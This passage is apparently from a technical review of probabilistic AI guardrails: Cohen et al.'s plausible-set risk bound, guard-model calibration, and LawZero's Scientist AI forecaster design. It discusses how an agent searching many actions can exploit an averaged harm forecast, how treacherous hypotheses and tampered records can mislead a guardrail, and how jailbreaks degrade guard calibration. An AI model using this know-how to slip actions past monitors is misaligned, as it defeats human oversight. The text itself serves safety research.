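A confidence of 90% applies to all the bounds together, not to each one separately. In at most one in ten of the histories that the truth could produce, misleading evidence pushes the truth out of the plausible set at some point. In the rest, every bound holds. But in a bad history many bounds can fail together, and the theorem doesn't limit the damage. If the hospital approves actions with a bound below 1% and δ is 0.1, the chance of approving a given action and having it cause harm could be as high as 11%. To bring that down to around one in a million, δ itself has to be about one in a million or less. With a prior of 0.1 on the truth, α then has to be below one in ten million, and the plausible set will include some very strange hypotheses.

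The method comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes a program that gradually takes over a person's work. The program keeps a set of plausible models of the person, chosen with the same cut, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities sum to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the program asks the person to decide. The paper proves that the true model leaves the set with probability at most α divided by its prior. The guardrail theorem is a variant of this result.

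They also tried the program on a toy problem in which a travel agent recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of her habits and α set to 10⁻¹⁴. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem puts the chance of ever losing the true one at about five in a billion. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the program asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit. So a system can still act with a very small α if the data quickly separate the hypotheses. But Cohen and colleagues included the true model on the list, and a restaurant recommendation reveals far more about the agent's habits than a day of normal operation does about a catastrophe.

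Cohen and colleagues' general theorem on how fast plausible hypotheses come to agree is much less encouraging. It limits the total squared error in predicting observations to (24/prior + 12)/α³, which is 252 million for a prior of 0.1 and an α of 0.01. That would allow serious disagreement over hundreds of millions of observations. They don't know whether the dependence on α can be improved. Hypotheses that agree about observations can also still disagree about a harm that nobody has observed, so the bound for such a harm may stay high indefinitely.

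### Why not simply use the average?

The average estimate is easier to calculate, and one unlikely hypothesis can't determine the result. However, it is less reliable when an AI agent is searching for actions that get approved. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a similar problem, in which designers penalise a reward-seeking agent for doing things that an imitation of a trusted person would be unlikely to do. If the imitation averages over every hypothesis about the person, it leaves some probability on bizarre behaviour, which the agent can exploit. If it instead uses the lowest probability given by any hypothesis in the plausible set, its probability for an action is no higher than the trusted person's, under the same condition on α.

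A guardrail has much the same problem with the signs reversed. An agent that tries thousands of actions may find one that is disastrous under a single hypothesis with a small weight, so the average forecast stays below the threshold. If the guardrail instead uses the highest forecast in the plausible set, the agent has to find an action that has a low forecast risk under every plausible hypothesis. If the truth is in the set, that action has a low risk.

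The plausible set also helps when somebody might tamper with the evidence. Data can't distinguish "harm has occurred" from "harm has been recorded" until the record first fails to match what happened. The data then start to favour the second hypothesis, because they come from the record, so a guardrail that waits for evidence will learn to predict recorded harm instead of actual harm. But with a small enough α, both hypotheses are very likely to be in the plausible set until that first failure. Bengio and colleagues point out that if the hypothesis about actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail can try to block the first attempt.

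### When no hypothesis is right

All of these results assume realizability, which means that the truth is one of the hypotheses and has a positive prior. Without it, the posteriors may never settle. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a fair coin and a guardrail that considers only two hypotheses, each biased by the same amount in opposite directions. Suppose the probability of heads is 70% under one and 30% under the other. Each head multiplies the ratio of the first posterior to the second by 7/3, and each tail divides it by 7/3. After 100 tosses, an excess of ten tails would be ordinary, and would favour the 30% hypothesis by nearly 5,000 to 1. Later an excess of heads will favour the 70% hypothesis just as strongly, and the posteriors will keep swinging back and forth.

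Suppose H is "the next three tosses are all heads". The true probability is 12.5%. During a run with unusually many tails, a guardrail with an α of 1% drops the 70% hypothesis and uses the 30% hypothesis, which gives a bound of 2.7%. The guardrail assigns very high confidence to this bound, even though it is less than a quarter of the true risk.

A hypothesis that is nearly right gives some protection. Suppose the hypothesis assigns every possible record of the data at least half the probability that the truth does. The proof with Ville's inequality then still shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis's posterior never falls below δ/2 times its prior, which is half the limit for the truth. But small errors compound, so a hypothesis that is only slightly wrong about each observation may not stay this close. If the probability it assigns can fall short of the truth's by 1%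 at every observation, the shortfall can reach a factor of about 23,000 after a thousand observations, and the hypothesis may well drop out of the plausible set.

Even if the near miss stays, the bound covers its forecast of harm, which may differ from the true risk. The same problem limits the version for independent data. When the true hypothesis is missing, the posterior settles on the hypotheses with the smallest relative entropy from it, which are those that best predict the observations. A model of the copying tool could predict ordinary test runs almost perfectly and still be completely wrong about what happens when a disk is full.

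Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many realistic settings, because a computational model of a person will always differ somewhat from the person. A guardrail would have to model the hospital, its staff and anyone who might attack it. Bengio and colleagues suggest deriving bounds from partial explanations instead, much as people tell cautionary stories about what might go wrong without describing the whole world. They list this as an open problem.

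### When the truth has a tiny prior

One way to make sure that the truth is on the list is to include a huge number of hypotheses. Cohen and colleagues consider the set of all computer programs, again with a prior that halves for every extra bit. The theorems allow this because they require only that the hypotheses be countable, meaning that they can be listed one after another. But the priors then become extremely small. A hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down, or about a dozen typed characters, gets a prior of about 10⁻³⁰, so 90% confidence would require an α below 10⁻³¹. Any serious theory of a hospital's computer system would take more than 100 bits, so α would have to be even smaller.

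A lower α never lowers the bound. It includes more hypotheses that the data have hardly tested, and some of them will predict disaster for almost any action. In Bengio and colleagues' simulated game, guardrails of this kind rejected nearly everything when α was small.

Evidence can make up for a small prior. Cohen and colleagues suggest collecting data first and treating the resulting posterior as the new prior. This is valid because the argument about W works from any starting moment. If half of the posterior weight is on hypotheses that confidently predict one result and half is on hypotheses that confidently predict another, a single observation nearly doubles the posterior of the true hypothesis. A hundred such observations could make up for a hundred bits. Progress is much slower if the rival hypotheses almost always agree with the true one and each errs at a different moment, because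 each error then eliminates only one rival.

Someone still has to choose α without knowing which hypothesis is true or how much weight it has. Cohen and colleagues advise setting α a few orders of magnitude below the true hypothesis's prior, but they can't offer general guidance on estimating that prior. If the estimate is a thousand times too high, δ is a thousand times larger than intended, and a bound meant to hold with 99.9% confidence gives no guarantee.

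We can avoid the estimate by keeping each hypothesis whose posterior is at least δ times its own prior, instead of using one cut for all hypotheses. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true hypothesis passes this test at every moment, whatever its prior is. *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement* (2020) uses the same ratio to give ranges for an unknown quantity that stay valid however long sampling continues. *Uncertainty quantification using martingales for misspecified Gaussian processes* (2020) applies it to unknown curves, and finds that a badly chosen prior makes the ranges wider but doesn't invalidate them. Small changes in the prior have only a small effect on the width.

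This works less well for a guardrail with an open-ended list of hypotheses. One might be that the tool behaves normally until next Friday and then destroys everything. No data collected before Friday count against this hypothesis, so its posterior never falls far below its prior and it always passes the test. It predicts certain harm for a move on Friday, so the bound on that move's risk is 1. A single cutoff α for all hypotheses would exclude it for being far-fetched. This is why the guardrail theorem needs α, and why somebody has to estimate how far-fetched the true hypothesis might be.

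The 2021 forum discussion *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* took up this difficulty when Cohen and colleagues announced their paper. A commenter argued that the true hypothesis would have an astronomically small prior, and that the important comparison was with the prior of treacherous hypotheses. These contain something like an agent of their own, which predicts accurately until a false prediction would do the most damage. Until then, data can't distinguish them from the true hypothesis. If a treacherous hypothesis needs 100 fewer bits than the true one, it starts with about 10³⁰ times the weight. The commenter thought a gap of 100 bits would not be surprising between models a trillion bits long.

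One of the paper's authors guessed the opposite. A treacherous hypothesis has to work out the truth and also determine when to depart from it, so the part that works out the truth should be simpler by itself. The commenter replied that part of a program can take more bits to write down than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it. Neither had a proof, and the disagreement still matters for guardrails. As long as the truth is in the plausible set, treacherous hypotheses that understate harm can't lower the set's highest forecast. But if they hold nearly all the weight, they push the truth below any α that would leave the guardrail usable.

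### Does the guarantee assume what it is meant to prove?

An unsigned 2026 note, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the theorem is nearly circular. The note was submitted to the forum LessWrong, whose automatic filter rejected it under a rule against text written with language models, so it has no authority beyond its argument. It accepts the mathematics but argues that enforcing realizability would require verifying that the hypotheses include an adequate model of the world wherever harm is at stake. According to the note, anyone who could verify that would already have solved most of the safety problem. It adds that the guarantee has no approximate version that would still hold if realizability fails.

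The charge of circularity is too strong, because the theorem requires only that the right hypothesis be somewhere on the list, and nobody has to know which one it is. Breadth alone can make this likely, and the set of all programs contains every theory that a computer can simulate. If this assumption, called realizability, fails but the list contains a close approximation to the right hypothesis, some protection remains, although it can disappear quickly.

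But the objection has more force against the claim that the bound is useful. A broad set of hypotheses makes the prior of the true one small, which requires a small α, and a small α leads the guardrail to refuse nearly everything. To get a bound that lets the hospital install patches, somebody has to argue that the true hypothesis has a prior of, say, at least one in a thousand, or that the data have already raised its probability to that level. This is a substantial claim about how well the guardrail's hypotheses describe the world, and the theorem doesn't establish it. If the claim is true, though, the theorem gives bounds for every later request. People can examine the claim in advance, for example by checking whether hypotheses built from older data gave reasonable weight to accidents that happened afterwards. Such checks would provide evidence but not proof, and they would be weakest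 for kinds of accident that have never happened.

The 2026 safety argument by Bengio and colleagues doesn't need realizability because it defines safety by the probability of harm under the ideal posterior instead of the true probability. The ideal posterior is the one that perfect Bayesian calculation would give from the available data. More computing power can then bring the forecaster closer to its target without new data, and the true hypothesis doesn't have to be among those considered. However, the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that are missing from the ideal posterior. If nothing in the data suggested that a full disk could be a problem, a forecaster could match the ideal posterior exactly, approve the move to the new server, and count as safe while the tool overwrote the records.

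## Training a network to estimate the probability of harm

In practice, a neural network must approximate the exact Bayesian calculation, and the meaning of its output depends on what developers train it to match. Most guard models in use learn from labels that record whether people consider a request forbidden. Forecasting systems can learn from records of whether an event happened. Bengio and colleagues want their forecaster to match the Bayesian posterior instead.

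Suppose a guardrail model returns 5% for the hospital's software patch:

| Training target | Where the data come from | What 5% means |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | People (or another model) who mark requests as allowed or forbidden | A labeller would call 5% of such patches forbidden |
| Resolved outcomes | Records of what followed earlier patches | Harm follows 5% of similar patches |
| Bayesian posterior | All the available evidence, plus a prior over hypotheses | The evidence and the prior together support a 5% chance of harm |

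### Why log loss rewards the true probability

A network that learns from yes-or-no data needs a penalty for each probability it gives. The usual one is log loss. If the network gives an event the probability q, the penalty is −ln q when the event happens and −ln(1 − q) when it doesn't. Now take all the cases that look the same to the network, and suppose the event happens in a fraction p of them. The average penalty is

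L(q) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q).

The slope of this curve is (q − p) / (q(1 − q)), which is negative when q is below p and positive when q is above it. The penalty therefore falls until q reaches p and rises afterwards, so it is lowest when q equals p. If p is 20%, the average penalty is 0.50 for a network that outputs 20%, 0.64 for one that outputs 5%, and 0.69 for one that outputs 50%.

A penalty with this property is called a proper scoring rule. The Brier score, the squared difference between q and the outcome (1 or 0), is also one. Some reasonable-looking penalties lack the property, such as the absolute difference between q and the outcome. Its average is p + q(1 − 2p), which is lowest at q = 0 whenever p is below one half, so it would train the network to output 0 for every harm with a probability below one half.

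The proof concerns cases that give the network the same input. If that input leaves out a user's earlier requests, the network's best estimate is an average over people with very different histories. The proof also assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to give a separate estimate for each distinct input. Real training only approximates these conditions, and training with log loss does very little to correct the estimates for extremely rare events.

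### What today's guard models learn

Llama Guard, a typical guard model, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned on labelled conversations and released in late 2023. It reads a list of forbidden categories and a conversation, then outputs "safe" or "unsafe". The probability it assigns to "unsafe" serves as a score.

Even with perfect training, that score is the probability that a labeller would object. Suppose 70% of labellers would flag a question about the lethal dose of a common painkiller, and one answer in 100,000 leads to a death. A perfect guard model would give 70%, while a perfect forecaster of deaths would give 0.001%. No formula converts the first number into the second, because 70% of labellers might also flag a crude joke that leads to no deaths.

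Guard models may also give poorly calibrated estimates of what they are trained to predict. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested nine guard models on twelve benchmarks, covering both users' requests and models' answers. A common measure of calibration sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the gaps between each bin's average confidence and its share of correct predictions. Liu and colleagues found that the models tended to be overconfident. Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks, which are requests disguised to get past a filter, and varied with which model had written the answer.

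One tested remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the model's log-odds by a constant fitted on separate examples. With a constant of 2, an output of 99% becomes about 91%. This helps when a model is overconfident on all kinds of requests. But suppose a score of 99% is correct 91% of the time on ordinary requests and 60% of the time on disguised ones. No single constant can fit both, and using a separate constant for each is difficult because a successful disguise makes the two hard to tell apart.

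These results are from 2024, and newer guard models may be better calibrated, but that wouldn't change what the score means. Labels remain popular because they cost little and because people can label a request for nerve-agent instructions without waiting for anyone to use the instructions.

### Learning from what happened

If the training data record whether H happened, the same log loss trains the network to estimate the probability of H. But such data are hard to get. A hospital will notice if a patch makes its records unusable, but a chatbot company rarely finds out what a user did with an answer.

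A guardrail also prevents people from observing some of the outcomes it would need to learn from. If it blocks every patch with an estimated risk above 5%, nobody finds out which of those patches would have been harmless, and an estimate that is too high may never be corrected. Outcomes after release also include harm that would have happened anyway, so the most reliable way to measure how much harm release adds is to withhold some answers at random and compare the outcomes. Hospitals could do that for patches that might slow the booking system down, but nerve-agent instructions are too dangerous to release at random.

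Data on elections, wars and prices are much better, and language models now forecast such events fairly well. In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched for news, reasoned about it and averaged several forecasts. Its Brier score was 0.179, compared with 0.149 for the human crowd on forecasting platforms. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

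ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks only about events that haven't happened yet, so no model can have read the answers in training. In the institute's October 2025 update, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101 and superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, scored 0.081. These scores are adjusted for question difficulty, and lower is better. The institute extrapolated that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a lot since GPT-4.5, so the gap has probably shrunk.

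Developers can also train a network directly on resolved outcomes. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from prediction markets. It matched the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 and was better calibrated.

All this is encouraging for a guardrail that has to judge whether a patch will crash a booking system, since many patches have done so. It is weaker evidence that a guardrail can estimate the probability of a catastrophe, because a forecaster can do very well on questions about elections without being able to distinguish a risk of one in a thousand from one in a million.

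### Amortized inference

The posterior covers harms that nobody has recorded, because hypotheses can predict events that have never happened. But an exact calculation would require weighing every hypothesis again for each new request. Amortized inference does most of this computation once, during training, and the trained network can then quickly approximate the exact result.

One way to train such a network is by simulation. Suppose a simulator produces 1,000 hospitals like the one in the first patch example. The patch is sound in 900 of them, and 45 of those see the odd error message. It is faulty in the other 100, and 50 of those see the message. The network takes as input whether the message appeared and is trained to estimate the probability that the patch is faulty. When the message appears, its log loss is lowest if it outputs 50/95, or 53%. This is the posterior that Bayes' rule gave,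 though the network never applied the rule. If the network has to predict harm instead, its best output is the average estimate, nearly 11%.

Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, trained networks this way on small statistical problems. Where the exact answer was available, the networks came very close to it, and in several settings they were more than 200 times faster than existing methods.

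Simulation requires generating complete examples from the prior, which is feasible for curves and small tables but not for whole worlds with hospitals, an internet and people who attack both. For real data, training can instead check the network's answers against one another. After the error message, the prior multiplied by the probability of the data was 0.045 for a sound patch and 0.050 for a faulty one, so the ratio of their posteriors should be 0.9. Suppose an untrained network gives 70% to sound and 30% to faulty, a ratio of 2.33. We could penalise it by the squared difference between the logarithms of the two ratios, which is about 0.91. The penalty is zero only when the network gives the correct posteriors, about 47% for sound and 53% for faulty.

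With a million hypotheses, Bayes' rule would require adding up a million products before giving any hypothesis its posterior probability, but training can compare two randomly chosen hypotheses at a time. If every ratio between posterior probabilities is right, the whole posterior is right, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) used related conditions to train a network that proposes causal diagrams in proportion to their posterior probabilities. Bengio and colleagues cite it as an early implementation.

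This is harder than in the patch example, which supplied the probability of the error message under each hypothesis. For a theory written in ordinary language, a network may have to estimate that probability too. Training then compares some of the network's estimates with others, so an error they share can go unnoticed. A network that gives the average estimate also doesn't provide the previous section's risk bound, which requires a search through individual hypotheses.

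### "Someone claimed X"

A general guardrail model would have to learn mostly from text. Ordinary language-model training applies log loss to the next word, which teaches a network what people are likely to write. If most web pages about a folk remedy call it harmless, "harmless" is a good prediction of the next word even if the remedy is poisonous.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a press release for the 2026 safety paper, presents the distinction between "someone claimed X is true" and "X is true" as a central design choice. Making this distinction is meant to let the system explain human text instead of imitating it.

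Contextualization converts raw text into suitable records. In the 2026 design, each record is either factual or a communication. A factual record gives a direct measurement, the output of a program, or a proven statement. A communication record states what a named source said, where, and when. Anything that doesn't clearly qualify as a factual record becomes a communication record. Bengio and colleagues use the example of the Flat Earth Society, whose FAQ stated in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards. The record is true because the society did publish the claim. The claim itself becomes a latent variable that the network has to infer, and it should get a negligible probability because it conflicts with nearly everything else in the data.

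The source and date of a claim matter because repetition sometimes adds no evidence. Suppose a website is twice as likely to call a drug safe when it is safe as when it isn't. If ten websites check independently and all call the drug safe, the odds that it is safe rise by a factor of about 1,000. If nine of them copied the first, the odds only double. Without the sources, the text looks the same in both cases.

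In many subjects, almost every record will be a communication record, so a network would get little direct practice in estimating whether anything is true. The 2026 design therefore requires the network to include "X is true" as a possible part of the explanation for any record that somebody claimed X. (The Explainer, a separate model, proposes other explanations.) If X helps explain who claimed what, training adjusts the probability of X even though nobody has measured X.

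This doesn't guarantee that the network will use "X is true" with its ordinary meaning. It might use the phrase to mean "experts believe X", which also explains why people claim X. Bengio and colleagues expect the network to learn the ordinary meaning because a single fact can explain measurements, translations, paraphrases and the claims of people who never met. Another meaning would require a more complicated explanation of the same data. They present this as an assumption that developers should test, for example with pairs of questions that differ only in whether they ask about a fact or about a claim.

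The assumption seems most plausible where measurements are plentiful. Doctors recommended bloodletting for centuries, and a network trained only on texts written before 1700 could easily confuse "doctors believe it works" with "it works", because the first would explain the medical texts at least as well as the second. A guardrail model could make the same kind of mistake about harms that victims rarely report.

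It is also hard to sort records into facts and claims. Training treats a factual record as true, but treats a communication record as a statement by a source that may be false. Suppose an intruder has edited a hospital's log. If the conversion labels the log a measurement, the network has no way to reject the false entry, whereas labeling it a claim by the logging software leaves tampering as a possible explanation. Treating records as claims by default is sensible here, although taken to an extreme it would leave hardly any measurements to anchor the meaning of "X is true". Bengio and colleagues give requirements for contextualization but no complete algorithm for it.

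The design also rules out starting from an existing language model, because the forecaster is allowed to learn only from converted records. Developers would have to convert an enormous amount of text and then train from scratch. Bengio and colleagues argue that the forecaster would lose no ability in principle, because one can recover the probability of the next word by asking how likely the text is to continue in any of the ways that begin with that word. They haven't tested whether a network trained this way would match an ordinary language model in practice.

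### An objective that is zero only at the posterior

The forecaster is trained to minimize an objective J, which measures its total error. Bengio and colleagues require J to be zero if every answer equals the posterior probability and positive otherwise. Log loss doesn't have this property. Even a perfect forecaster has an average log loss of 0.50 on events with a probability of 20%, so a developer who sees a loss of 0.55 can't tell how much of it better training could remove. If the objective meets the requirement, any value above zero is avoidable error.

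One objective of this kind is the average squared gap between the forecaster's answers and the posterior, but nobody can compute the posterior. The challenge is to find an objective that developers can compute, like the ratio check for the patch. Bengio and colleagues don't commit to a formula. They describe training in general terms as the removal of inconsistencies, and they leave efficient approximation of the posterior to future work.

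Consistency between answers is not enough, because a forecaster could give the patch a 1% chance of being faulty, base all its other answers on that figure, and never contradict itself. The objective also has to compare the forecaster's answers with the prior and the data. In the patch example, the products 0.045 and 0.050 provide that comparison.

The objective must also give enough weight to the harm questions that the guardrail asks. J is a weighted average of the penalties for all the training questions, and the 2026 design requires these harm questions to have a minimum share of the weight, which designers set. Suppose each penalty runs from 0 to 1 and harm questions have one ten-thousandth of the weight. A forecaster could then get every harm question completely wrong and add at most 0.0001 to J.

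Training isn't guaranteed to find the best solution, even when the objective has only one. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that more computing power makes a network more likely to come close to that solution, and that their system should therefore become safer as it grows. They contrasted this with experiments in which more training made current models more prone to deception. The argument is reasonable if extra computing power reduces the remaining error on harm questions. The 2026 paper assumes that it does, and specifically that the share of questions on which the forecaster is noticeably wrong goes to zero as training continues.

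From this assumption, Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of overconfident answers goes to zero. In one version of the definition, an answer is overconfident if the forecaster gives a harm a probability below 5% while the posterior is above 10%. Even a small share of such answers may include a dangerous request. A guardrail can also allow for a known error. If the estimate is never off by more than one percentage point and people want to keep the posterior risk below 5%, the guardrail should release only what the forecaster puts below 4%. But measuring the error requires some independent knowledge of the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues leave that measurement to future work.

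### Keeping consequences out of training

Letting a guardrail keep learning from its own forecasts, by scoring them once the outcomes are known, is dangerous because a forecast can change the outcome. Suppose that when the bank from the first section is given a published forecast of 5%, depositors stay calm and it fails with probability 5%. A published forecast of 99% starts a run, and the bank then fails with probability 99%. Both forecasts are right, but the average log loss is 0.20 for the first and 0.06 for the second, because a nearly certain event is easier to predict. Training on these scores would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank. The proof that average log loss is lowest at the true probability works only if the forecast can't change that probability.

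The 2026 design therefore requires consequence-invariant training. The objective, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing between saved versions must not favour a forecaster because of the effects of releasing its answers. This applies both to effects that occurred and to effects that someone only predicted or wanted. It rules out training the forecaster on whether users approved of its answers, as well as the common practice of running two versions for a month and keeping the one with the smaller error in use.

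A later training run can still include what happened after a forecast as an ordinary record. From the bank's collapse, the next forecaster could learn that publishing a forecast of 99% causes a run, which is useful for a guardrail to predict, without being rewarded for causing one. Companies will find this distinction awkward to maintain, because managers will want to replace a guardrail that lets a serious harm through and may pick the candidate that would have performed better. The design allows them to add the accident to the training data, but not to select forecasters by their record in deployment.

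Bengio and colleagues use the distinction between observing and intervening to have the forecaster predict the effects of its own answers. If you learn that a respected analyst has forecast a bank failure, the forecast is evidence about the bank's accounts. If you set the published number yourself, you learn nothing about the accounts, but the number can still frighten depositors. The forecaster must treat its own released answer as an intervention, so that the answer affects only its beliefs about the future. Developers could teach this with small invented worlds in which a forecast changes the outcome.

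In the bank example, forecasts of 5% and 99% would each be accurate once their own effects are counted. The ordinary code around the forecaster then chooses between them by a published rule, such as preferring the one with less risk of harm. The 2025 proposal had instead suggested predicting what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist or has no influence. That would suit an election forecast, but not a guardrail, which must estimate what an answer will cause.

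Consequences could also affect training less directly, through the forecaster's beliefs about the past. Suppose the forecaster gives a 20% probability to the hypothesis that the hospital's copying tool overwrites files, and a 60% chance that records will be lost if it does. These estimates imply a 12% risk from moving the records. But when asked directly about the move, the forecaster answers 2%. Training can remove the mismatch by raising the direct answer to 12%, or by lowering the probability of the overwriting hypothesis until the implied risk is 2%. Lowering that probability would be wrong, because the logs support the hypothesis as much as they did before.

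Bengio and colleagues sketch an objective in two parts that blocks the second route:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

Here D is the fixed data. Q_past is the forecaster's answers about the data, their causes and the mechanisms that explain them. Q_future is its answers about what will happen, including the effects of release. The symbol sg means "stop-gradient", which treats a quantity as a constant when calculating how to change the network. The first part fits Q_past to the data. The second adjusts Q_future to agree with Q_past, while sg prevents corrections from passing back through Q_past.

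Suppose the penalty is the squared difference between the direct answer f and the implied risk 0.6w, where w is the probability of the overwriting hypothesis. With f = 0.02 and w = 0.2, the slope of the penalty is −0.2 with respect to f and +0.12 with respect to w. Training moves against the slope, so it would raise f and lower w. The stop-gradient sets the slope for w to zero, so the penalty changes only f.

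In a real network, the same internal weights would probably produce both kinds of answer, so an update that raises f could shift w as a side effect, even though no correction passes through w directly. Developers might use separate networks or train the two parts in turn, but each choice has drawbacks. Bengio and colleagues offer the construction as one way to meet the ban on explicit rewards for consequences, but they haven't analysed whether it meets their stricter, formal requirement.

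The construction also assumes that future events will be produced by mechanisms that were already at work in the past. This is quite plausible for the copying tool, since a full disk will behave next year as it did last year. For the construction to cover a new kind of catastrophe, that catastrophe would have to be a new combination of familiar mechanisms, and the data would have to contain enough information about each of them.

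Consequence invariance is formally a symmetry requirement. Suppose two futures share a past and are equally probable under the prior, and we swap them throughout the model of the world. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats each forecaster exactly as it treats that forecaster's counterpart after the swap. A process that rewarded forecasters for bringing about one of the two futures would violate this requirement, because after the swap the reward would be for bringing about the other.

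Bengio and colleagues use a marker on a number line to illustrate what symmetry can exclude. The marker moves one step left or right, and the published forecast influences the direction, but the chance of a step either way always stays between 25% and 75%. To steer the marker towards 5 from everywhere on the line, a forecaster must push it right whenever it is below 5, including at 3 and −3. But under mirror symmetry, a forecaster that pushes right at 3 must push equally hard to the left at −3, so it cannot steer towards 5 from everywhere. It can still steer towards 0, because reflecting the line leaves 0 in place.

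The example also shows the weakness of the requirement. Protection depends on an equally probable counterpart, and it is hard to say what the counterpart of a mass poisoning would be. The definition guarantees many swaps at the level of random noise, but Bengio and colleagues don't analyse how many useful swaps people could express in questions to the forecaster. They also say that the requirement is difficult to test from a system's outward behaviour, and that its exact relation to the simpler ban on rewards for consequences needs more work. At present the simpler ban is more practical, because an auditor can look for a forbidden reward in the training code.

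### What LawZero has built

The 2026 paper is theoretical and presents no trained forecaster. In a non-technical overview, LawZero describes the planned system as a generator of ideas checked by a neutral estimator, and calls contextualization one of the key ingredients. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from the chip maker NVIDIA, which it said would be essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. The announcement gave no experimental results.

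At LawZero's launch, Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then persuade donors, governments or AI companies to pay for training at the scale of the leading models, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. He said a guardrail has to be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. The method therefore has to work at large scale, which a small demonstration would not establish.

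TRT World also reported that LawZero would train its system with open-source models. The 2026 design doesn't allow the final forecaster to start from one, but Bengio and colleagues suggest an experiment in which researchers continue training an existing language model on contextualized records with the new objective, then measure whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. It would be useful to compare this model with a copy that had the same extra training on the same text in its original form, and to test both on topics where most of the text is wrong and good measurements exist. If contextualization works as intended, the first model's answers should match the measurements more often.

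## Generating and weighing explanations for a particular request

The risk bound described earlier requires a search through individual hypotheses, even though a trained forecaster could answer each harm question with a single number. A complete hypothesis about the world is too large to search for, so in 2024 Bengio and colleagues suggested using partial explanations instead. For a question to a chatbot, a partial explanation might cover who is asking, why, and what could result from an answer. In the 2026 design, a separate model called the Explainer proposes these explanations.

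### What a partial explanation leaves out

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a common heart medicine is dangerous. Whether somebody suffers serious poisoning because of the answer depends on the user's intentions, who else lives in the house, how the medicine acts on the heart, how quickly an ambulance arrives, and much else. Thirty yes-or-no facts of this kind can combine in more than a billion ways.

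"The requester wants to poison somebody" is a partial explanation. It specifies only the requester's intent, so its harm probability is an average over everything else that affects the outcome, such as whether the requester can get the medicine, whether they lose their nerve, and whether the victim reaches a hospital in time.

Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the equations of quantum physics apply to large molecules, but solving them soon takes too much computation, so chemists use simpler approximations that work in a narrower domain. The researchers expect a forecaster with limited computing power to do the same. If it can't work out what a very detailed theory implies, it will tend to underestimate how well the theory fits the data and give more weight to simpler theories. This is mostly helpful, but it's a drawback for a guardrail when a danger becomes apparent only after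 a long calculation. The guardrail could give less weight to a theory that predicts the danger just because the theory takes a lot of computation to use.

Bengio and colleagues class intentions, thoughts and beliefs as unobservable, so the forecaster can only infer the probability that a requester has a particular purpose. The forecaster's estimate can still be right or wrong, because the prior and the data determine the ideal posterior probability of a hostile purpose.

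Users' statements about themselves are also evidence. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* describes treating contested claims in the training data as claims that may be false, and a guardrail can treat "I'm a nurse" the same way. A poisoner could write that sentence too, though a nurse is more likely to.

### What the Explainer does

It is fairly easy to estimate how likely a poisoner is to ask about a dangerous dose, but harder to estimate how likely someone who asks is to be a poisoner, because that requires considering every other reason for asking. The 2025 proposal uses wet grass as an example. Rain makes grass wet, but to work backwards from wet grass to rain, one also has to consider snow, sleet and sprinklers.

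The Explainer makes the calculation manageable by choosing a small set of latent statements that may matter for the request. For the heart medicine, it might propose "the requester wants to poison somebody" and "the requester can get the medicine". It can also propose a chain or diagram of how the statements depend on each other. The forecaster then estimates how likely each statement is to be true, and how likely H is if those statements are true.

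Suppose the forecaster gives a 50% chance that a would-be poisoner can get the medicine, and a 40% chance that poisoning follows if so. If we ignore other ways of causing harm, the harm probability for a hostile requester is 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2. In general, the estimate is

Q(H | x) = Σ Q(z | x) × Q(H | x, z),

where Q is the forecaster's probability, x is the request with its context, and z runs over the possible combinations of true and false for the proposed statements. With two statements there are four combinations, and the forecaster can evaluate all of them. With thirty it can't, so it draws a sample of combinations according to their probabilities and averages the harm probabilities. This is a Monte Carlo estimate, one that replaces a long sum with random samples.

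The forecaster can also skip the statements and estimate the probability of H directly. Bengio and colleagues compare the direct estimate to a quick intuition, which may be incoherent or unreliable on unfamiliar requests. They compare the averaged estimate to judging a mathematical conjecture using a proof sketch. A good sketch can justify more confidence than a guess from the conjecture alone.

If all the forecaster's probabilities were correct, the direct estimate and the full average would be equal, whichever statements the Explainer proposed. Averaging helps a real network because the separate probabilities may be easier to learn. Police and hospital records contain evidence about how often poisoners succeed, while hardly any records link a chatbot question to a later poisoning. But averaging doesn't remove errors in the separate probabilities. If the forecaster puts the chance of a hostile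 purpose at a tenth of its correct value, the average leaves out most of the risk.

In training, the Explainer suggests unobserved facts that could account for a record, such as an author's motive for making a claim, and the forecaster learns to estimate how probable they are. At run time, the Explainer picks statements for the averaged estimate, and the system can show users these statements along with the estimate. Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to save computation, not as an independent source of truth, because the forecaster supplies all the probabilities. But the choice of statements affects the estimate whenever the forecaster is imperfect, and the guardrail may miss the danger completely if none of the statements describes a hostile purpose.

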